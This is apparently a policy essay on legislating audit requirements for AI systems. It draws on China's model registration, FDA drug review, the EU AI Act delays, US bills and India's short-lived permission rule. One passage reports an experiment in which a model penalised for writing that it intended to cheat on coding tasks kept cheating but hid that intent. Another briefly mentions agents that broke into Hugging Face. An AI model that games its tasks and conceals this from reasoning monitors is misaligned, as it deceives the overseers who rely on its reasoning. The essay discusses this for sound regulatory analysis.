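The experience is most relevant to a version of the audit condition that would require a supervisor to rule out hidden objectives in a language model. A government can grant access to Chinese auditors' files by changing its policy, but it can't supply a missing scientific method that way. A legislature that wants the condition to be temporary should therefore name evidence that developers already know how to produce, or set a date on which it must vote again.

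### Registration in China

China requires pre-launch permission on a much larger scale, and its AI industry has kept growing. Companies must complete a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before they offer a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and officials can withhold acceptance.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 to explain how China's review process works. A company submits its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts for testing the model. If the officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, so no company formally fails, but some may repeat these steps for a long time.

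The regulator has sped up, from about 37 completed filings a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. It completed 446 filings in 2025, which brought the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Products that just call a model already on the list need only a simpler local registration, and 224 of the 357 products added in September and October took that route. Generative AI had 602 million users in China by the end of 2025, according to a report covered by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026).

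Much less is known about waiting times, because the CAC doesn't publish refusals or application dates. Baidu had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users by March 2023 but couldn't open it to the public until August, when the first eight approved models came out. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes this late start to heavy regulation. An anonymous employee in Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* describes failing once, for unclear reasons, and passing after "months". Apple's AI features won approval in July 2026, more than 20 months after their American launch, according to Tate (2026) in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*. Some of that time may have gone on finding partners, since Apple will reportedly work with Baidu and Alibaba there.

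Developers in China also lobbied, and they had more success than Sundesert's backers. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this standard "effectively impossible" and says scholars and companies, including Baidu, got the rules softened by July. The government had its own reasons to relax them, since the economy was weak and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind.

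DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, disproved some observers' prediction that censorship would keep Chinese models behind. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* cites the Stanford scholar Xu Chenggang, who had thought they were unlikely to approach ChatGPT's level. However, the registration rules apply to public services, so a company can keep developing a model while it waits, and can launch it abroad first.

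China's experience shows that a large country can require permission for AI services without stopping their spread. It is weaker evidence about the audit requirement. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says that companies must disclose technical documents and describe their human oversight, but the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials concentrate on content. An official can object to a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square without knowing how the model produced it.

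### What an inspectable design costs

Whether developers redesign their systems depends heavily on how much accuracy they would lose. For tabular data, meaning records with a fixed list of fields such as age and pulse, they often lose very little. Rudin's case against COMPAS included three short rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

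In a medical case similar to the triage model, American researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Patients with asthma died less often in those records only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could be sure what else it had learned, so the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients and chose a less accurate model.

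Two decades later, Rich Caruana of Microsoft and several colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few curves for pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at the asthma curve, see the mistake and remove it. Using a model that doctors could inspect no longer meant giving up accuracy. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranked the first as riskier 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest, a common opaque method.

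With images, how much accuracy an auditable design loses depends on whether experts can name the relevant features. In 2020, researchers at Stanford and Google tested models that first detect named features, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then base their answer on those features alone. These models graded arthritis slightly more accurately than an ordinary network but identified bird species in photographs about two percentage points less often. Somebody has to label the features in thousands of training images, and the part of the model that detects bone spurs is still an opaque network. But an auditor can check whether it finds the spurs, which is easier than checking a diagnosis with no intermediate steps.

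Language models designed to be inspectable cost far more than ordinary ones. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small models in which they had forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They could then completely trace simple behaviours, such as how a model chooses a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program. The parts responsible were about 16 times smaller than in equally capable ordinary models. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and they were far weaker than the models people use. If a company spends one cent on computing for an answer it sells for five cents, a hundredfold increase would raise its cost to a dollar.

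Other designs may sacrifice less capability. In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that builds its outputs from concepts people can inspect. The company says the model is about 90% as capable as comparable models. That loss would be modest for a tool that summarises medical notes but serious for a developer competing to have the world's best model. An auditor would also have to check that each concept's label describes what the concept does.

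### Keeping written reasoning readable

Frontier developers have put more effort into an easier kind of inspectability, keeping their models' written reasoning readable. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations urged developers to preserve this readability and to measure whether their training methods damage it.

Readable reasoning can also cost more. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. A company facing strong competition has little reason to pay for that computing voluntarily, and written reasoning has already become less useful in some of the newest models. The audit condition would give developers a reason to pay, because regulators might keep a model off the market if nobody could follow its reasoning.

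The rule could also encourage developers to make models' reasoning merely look good. In an experiment OpenAI published in March 2025, researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but largely stopped mentioning it. The researchers recommended against training models' written reasoning in this way. A regulator that refused every model with suspicious reasoning would push developers towards that kind of training, even if none of them meant to deceive anyone.

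### Designing for the inspection

Volkswagen's emissions software is the best-known case of a product designed to pass an inspection. The company wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States but couldn't meet the nitrogen oxide limits at a cost and performance that would attract buyers. It sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the high emissions by taking measurements while driving the cars.

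The triage vendor could face the same temptation. A real redesign would cost it €4 million, plus €3 million in lost earnings over the 30 months of sales. If it could pass off the opaque model as inspectable at no cost, it would save €7 million. If it had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed €70 million to deter it. The temptation grows with the cost of an inspectable design, so fraud is a bigger danger with language models than with points tables.

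Designing for the test can be legal. European carmakers, for example, learned to prepare cars for official fuel tests in ways the rules allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia tests, found that new cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. The gap grew because the cars improved much more in the laboratory than on the road.

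A triage vendor might submit a points table with six inputs, one of which is a "clinical concern" score from a neural network. An inspector could add up every patient's points and still not know why some patients wait. Models that predict from named features can have a subtler version of this fault. Researchers have found that a feature's score sometimes carries information that its label doesn't describe, so a score labelled "bone spur" might also encode which hospital took the X-ray.

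Chinese developers have also had to design their models for a test. They prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check that their models give safe answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the models should refuse, according to press reports summarised in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). About half of the questions the models should refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies clean their training data and add filters, and some chatbots end the conversation after too many sensitive questions. The tests changed how the models behaved on the subjects they covered, but gave developers no particular reason to make the models easier to understand.

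A supervisor can make this harder by checking how products perform in use, as the EU did in 2017 when it added road tests to its approval process for new cars. For a triage model, the supervisor could check hospital records some months after launch, which would reveal a dangerous model even if its points table looked tidy.

### Which systems would change and which would wait

Developers would most likely redesign systems that work on tabular data, such as those used for triage, credit scoring and selecting people for fraud checks. When *g* is close to zero, the triage vendor in the example should redesign if auditing its opaque model would take more than ten months. Small vendors are the exception because they have few sales over which to spread the cost. Published methods and free software would help them by reducing *K*.

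The rule would probably change the design of some medical imaging systems and stall the deployment of others. When specialists can name the features that matter, as they can for knee arthritis, developers can build a workable system that regulators can inspect. But if a network relies on patterns that no specialist recognises, redesigning it would remove what makes it useful. Its developer would do better to wait while the regulator tests it on diagnosed cases, as the FDA already does.

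For products built on language models, the cheapest redesign is often to restrict what the model can do without changing the model itself. In UpDoc's insulin software, a language model talks to the patient, but a fixed formula sets the dose. Companies that sell agents could similarly limit the actions their agents can take. This works only where a developer can separate the dangerous decision from the conversation. That isn't possible for a chatbot that gives psychotherapy, because the conversation is the treatment.

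The rule would be most likely to stall deployment of general-purpose frontier models. Their developers can't yet make them fully inspectable at a price customers would pay, and models become outdated quickly. If rivals' newer models replace one after nine months, a ten-month audit would take up all the time its developer had to sell it. The loss would be smaller if every developer had to wait, since older models would stay competitive for longer, but rivals in countries without the rule could still move ahead. Developers would probably lobby before leaving a market as large as the EU or the United States, because leaving would cost them a great deal.

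Even for tabular systems, the rule would change designs only if an inspectable model reached the market sooner than an opaque one. Suppose the supervisor put every application in one queue, and the vendor's inspectable model also had to wait 18 months. The vendor would then earn 18 × 0.9 − 4 = €12.2 million from the inspectable model, compared with €18 million from the opaque one, so it would keep the opaque model and wait.

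## Who waits when the regulator is not ready?

An audit condition has to specify whether a system can be deployed before the supervisor has finished, or even started, auditing it. This default determines who is harmed by a shortage of inspectors. Banning deployment until the supervisor decides hurts the developer and the people its system would have helped, while allowing deployment until the supervisor objects hurts the people who use faulty systems.

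### Refusal, silence and provisional permission

American drug law sets different defaults for testing a drug and selling it. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its plans and may start 30 days later unless the FDA objects. To sell the drug, the company must wait for approval, however long that takes.

The 30-day rule is safer than it sounds, because the FDA can put a trial on hold if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risks, but the FDA has to review the file in time. Under a similar rule, a hospital could begin a small trial of a triage model after 30 days unless the regulator found that records were missing.

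If silence allowed full deployment, an overloaded supervisor would let through every model it couldn't audit in time. The supervisor in the earlier example received 40 applications a year and could audit 12. After a year, the other 28 models would still be waiting if silence meant refusal, but would be in hospitals unaudited if it meant consent. If one model in ten is faulty, about three of those 28 would be faulty.

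The two defaults also reward different behaviour. Under refusal, a developer wants to send a complete file and wants the supervisor to have enough staff. Officials have less reason to hurry, since the public will blame them for a harmful model they approved but seldom for patients whom a delayed model would have saved. Under consent by silence, officials have to review the riskiest applications first, which is useful. But a developer gains if they run out of time, so it might submit a very long application just before a holiday. Officials might respond by asking a question on the last day to pause the deadline. If a legislature cuts the supervisor's budget, the effect is close to a ban under refusal and to deregulation under consent by silence.

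Provisional permission lets a developer deploy a system with limits, such as a maximum number of users or a ban on certain uses. A limit on users reduces benefits and harms in the same proportion. Suppose an unaudited triage model has a 90% chance of being sound and a 10% chance of being faulty. If every hospital used it, a sound model would save ten patients a year and a faulty one would kill 200, for an average of 11 net deaths a year (0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 10). Using it on only 5% of patients would cause one-twentieth as many, which is still worse than refusing it.

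The limit is worthwhile if the supervisor learns from it. Six months at 5% would mean about 0.3 lives lost on average, but a faulty model would kill about five patients in that time, and a hospital watching closely might well notice. The sound models could then go into full use without waiting years for an audit. If a faulty model in full use killed only ten patients a year, the same trial would usually reveal nothing. But full permission would then save eight lives a year on average, so the limit would mostly delay the benefits.

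Provisional permission also tends to last. Since 1992 the FDA has given some drugs accelerated approval on early evidence, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found that companies hadn't finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of 278 such approvals, and that about a third of those trials were past their planned completion dates. In 2011 the FDA gave this kind of approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial showed in 2019 that it didn't work, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. A legislature could avoid this by making provisional permission expire on a fixed date unless the supervisor renews it, although an understaffed supervisor might renew everything.

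### What drug companies pay for faster decisions

Fees and deadlines can increase a regulator's capacity. Around 1990, the FDA typically took more than two years to approve a new drug. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. The application fee was $100,000 in 1993. By fiscal year 2026, it was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data, and companies also paid about $440,000 a year for each approved product. Small companies can get the fee waived for their first application.

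In return, the FDA accepted targets that tightened as it hired people. It had to decide 55% of the applications it received in fiscal 1994 on time, and 90% by 1997. The deadline was 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for one that offered a major advance. For new drugs, the deadlines are now ten months and six, starting after a two-month check that the application is complete. A drug isn't automatically approved when the FDA misses a deadline, so patients don't bear the risk when the agency is late.

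Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Approval times were already declining before the fees began, so the fees probably don't explain the whole drop. But it's hard to see how the FDA could have nearly halved approval times without several hundred extra reviewers.

A similar fee would pay for a lot of audit work in AI. At $250,000 a year for each expert, $4.7 million pays for about 19 people for a year. If each does ten months of audit work, the total is roughly 190 person-months, which is well above the lowest estimate for auditing a frontier model but less than half the highest. A triage model that took five person-months to audit would need a fee of about $125,000. Small vendors would need something like the drug law's waiver. Even with the fees, regulators can't hire experts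 who don't exist yet, which is a good reason to copy the gradual targets.

Deadlines may have made some decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote about drug-style approval for AI, and several colleagues found in 2012 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterward than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff had disputed an earlier version of the analysis. But according to the audit office, companies withdrew 3.1% of new drugs for safety reasons in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% in the eight years after, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

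The larger worry is dependence on the industry. Drug companies' fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates new targets with the companies before Congress renews it. The companies care most about fast decisions. Until 2002, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, although that is when rare side effects appear. An AI supervisor whose fees paid only for audits before deployment would likewise have no fee money for monitoring systems afterward.

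The FDA may collect fees from companies only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a set level, so lawmakers can't replace that funding with the fees. A similar clause would make it harder to turn an audit condition into a ban by cutting the regulator's budget.

### When the rules wait instead

The EU has dealt with its lack of readiness by delaying the rules. Its AI Act originally applied the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including triage models, from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, but the standards bodies missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing them. Many countries also had no supervisor in place.

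In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The duties would start only after the Commission had decided that standards or other guidance were ready, with six months' notice for stand-alone systems and 12 for products. Without that decision, they would start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products. The European Parliament and the member states removed the readiness condition but kept the two dates, and the amendments took effect in July 2026.

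Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around. But nothing guarantees that standards and supervisors will be ready by December 2027, and if they aren't, the EU will face the same pressure to delay that it faced over medical devices. The Commission's version would have started the duties early if the standards came early. It would also have let the Commission, which is responsible for much of the preparation, decide when that preparation was complete.

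Patients carry the risk during the extra 16 months, although medical device and data protection law still apply. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless the developer significantly changes their design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply, but by a later deadline. The delay therefore gives a vendor with an opaque triage model a reason to sell it to private hospitals before December 2027 and avoid redesigning it afterward.

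O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose a different trigger in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI. They suggest that some AI rules should take effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with them, and they call this an automatability trigger. A legislature would pass the rule now and set a maximum compliance cost, and the rule would take effect once automation had brought the cost down to that maximum. If compliance cost a triage vendor €400,000 today and the cost halved every year, a rule with a €50,000 maximum would take effect in three years.

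O'Keefe and Frazier generally place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, and the idea addresses concerns on both sides. Regulation won't start while it is expensive, which reassures people who fear it will come too early, and those who fear it will come too late don't have to win another vote to start it. Small companies would benefit most, because compliance is a greater burden for them. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over tasks such as testing models, compiling reports on the results and watching for incidents.

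This trigger suits an audit condition poorly, though, because it measures the vendor's costs rather than the supervisor's capacity. A vendor's AI might produce a perfect file for €1,000 while the supervisor still had only two inspectors to read it. Cheap paperwork could even lengthen the queue, since more companies would apply. O'Keefe and Frazier recognise that automated compliance works best if supervisors automate their own work too. The trigger could instead be a test of the supervisor, such as how many planted faults its auditors find. AI still seems poor at judging safety evidence, so that test might take much longer to pass than one based on paperwork.

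Any trigger also needs someone to decide that it has been met. California has waited since 1976 for its energy commission to find that there is a way to dispose of nuclear waste. An official who disliked an AI rule could similarly postpone it forever by never declaring that its trigger had been met. A final date, like those in the EU's amendments, would prevent this.

### What the US does now, and what three bills would change

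American developers can release a frontier model without anyone's approval, although officials have influenced the terms of two releases through voluntary reviews that President Trump set up in June. No statute sets a deadline for the officials or requires them to give reasons. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September, weeks after he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two safety bills. Two weeks before the accord, ARI and its allies had complained that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow.

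Three bills would replace this with a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | What a developer needs before release | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The regulator's approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model that meets the government's safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |
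| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No approval, and no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

The MONITOR Act would make refusal the default. If such a law takes effect before there are qualified verifiers, it stops every new frontier model, so its start date matters as much as its tests.

The SAFE AI Act would let evaluators see the most. They would test models before a company used them, even internally, so the tests would cover systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. But most of this would not begin until 18 months after the bill became law, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. That is a long time in frontier model development, though it isn't obviously too long to hire and train evaluators for several companies.

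During those 18 months, the commerce secretary could still issue emergency orders to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) reserves this power for "a serious and immediate danger". The government would therefore need some evidence of danger to halt a model, whereas under an audit condition, being unable to audit it would be enough. Until the evaluators arrived, officials would have to find that evidence with the few testers they have now.

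The FRONTIER Act would let developers keep selling models while auditors got ready. The version published in July defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Every developer of such a model would have to report incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. Congress's audit office would monitor whether there were enough licensed verifiers, according to a summary by PRIA, which is a sensible precaution that other bills could copy. But because developers wouldn't need an audit before release, a shortage of verifiers would leave models on the market unaudited.

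A delay is more dangerous if the same law cancels other supervision. The bill's first draft, in June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the federal regulator had needed 18 months to hire staff, developers could have spent half of those three years with little supervision. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits, for example, could go ahead while a federal regulator was hiring. But the separate bill that Senate leaders were negotiating in September would override state laws, according to Stan.

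An earlier bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would have gone furthest by barring developers from deploying an advanced system until it met federal safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy would have tested each system, including its training data and weights. The department runs nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it would have had more computing power than most AI supervisors, but it would still have had to hire many people who could test models.

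### India's two-week permission rule

India tried requiring permission without building any capacity first. On 1 March 2024, its IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The ministry gave them 15 days to report what they had done to comply, but didn't explain how to apply, how the government would judge a model or how long a decision would take. Lawyers also doubted that an advisory could create such a duty.

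Start-ups and investors objected immediately. Within days, a minister said the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and didn't apply to start-ups, though the advisory contained no such exemption. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models.

The episode was too short to show how a permission rule affects an AI industry, but it suggests that developers won't tolerate a rule with no application process, and that a government will struggle to defend such a rule if it has nobody ready to take applications. China's filing system, which also lets officials withhold permission, has lasted much longer, and companies there at least know roughly what to submit.

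### Choices for the drafters

A legislature could set different defaults depending on what is blocking the audit. If the triage vendor withheld its records, the supervisor would refuse the model until the vendor produced them. If the vendor had supplied everything but the supervisor had no inspector free, the hospital would get provisional permission to use the model after a deadline. The vendor would then gain nothing by obstructing the audit, and a legislature couldn't impose a ban by underfunding the supervisor.

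This requires someone to decide whether the supervisor's staffing or the vendor's records caused the delay, and each side would blame the other. An early completeness check, like the FDA's, would settle many of these disputes. The law could list the records a vendor must supply and let the supervisor stop the clock only if one is missing. A court could review that decision fairly easily, since it would only have to check the documents against the list. A decision to block a model as unsafe, which companies could challenge in federal court under the Senate negotiators' plan, would be harder to review.

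A system that regulators couldn't inspect even with complete records and enough staff needs a separate rule. Provisional permission makes sense if a trial or monitoring could supply the missing evidence, as they often could for triage systems. It makes much less sense for a frontier model whose developer wants to publish the weights, because the developer can't take them back when the permission expires.

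The drafters would also have to decide how long permission lasts. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan for "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, which would suit models that change often. But each retest takes staff away from new applications. If the supervisor that can do 12 audits a year had to retest every approved model annually, it would have no time for new models once it had approved 12.

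Relying on foreign approvals could save regulators a lot of work. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster route for drugs already approved by trusted regulators, including those of the US, the EU and Japan. It aims to decide the simplest of these applications within 60 days and can still refuse them. A small country that couldn't hire a hundred AI auditors might reasonably rely on foreign approvals in the same way.

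Relying on another country's regulator can also spread that regulator's mistakes. Other countries largely accepted American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, much of which the US regulator had delegated to Boeing employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, European officials reviewed the aircraft themselves before letting it fly again.

For AI, a country could accept a foreign audit of the underlying model, which is often the same everywhere, and check for itself how local hospitals use it. A triage model that works well in Boston may still misjudge patients in Nairobi, where malaria is a much more common cause of fever. To rely on the foreign audit, the country would need the full audit file and proof that its hospitals were running the version the foreign supervisor examined.
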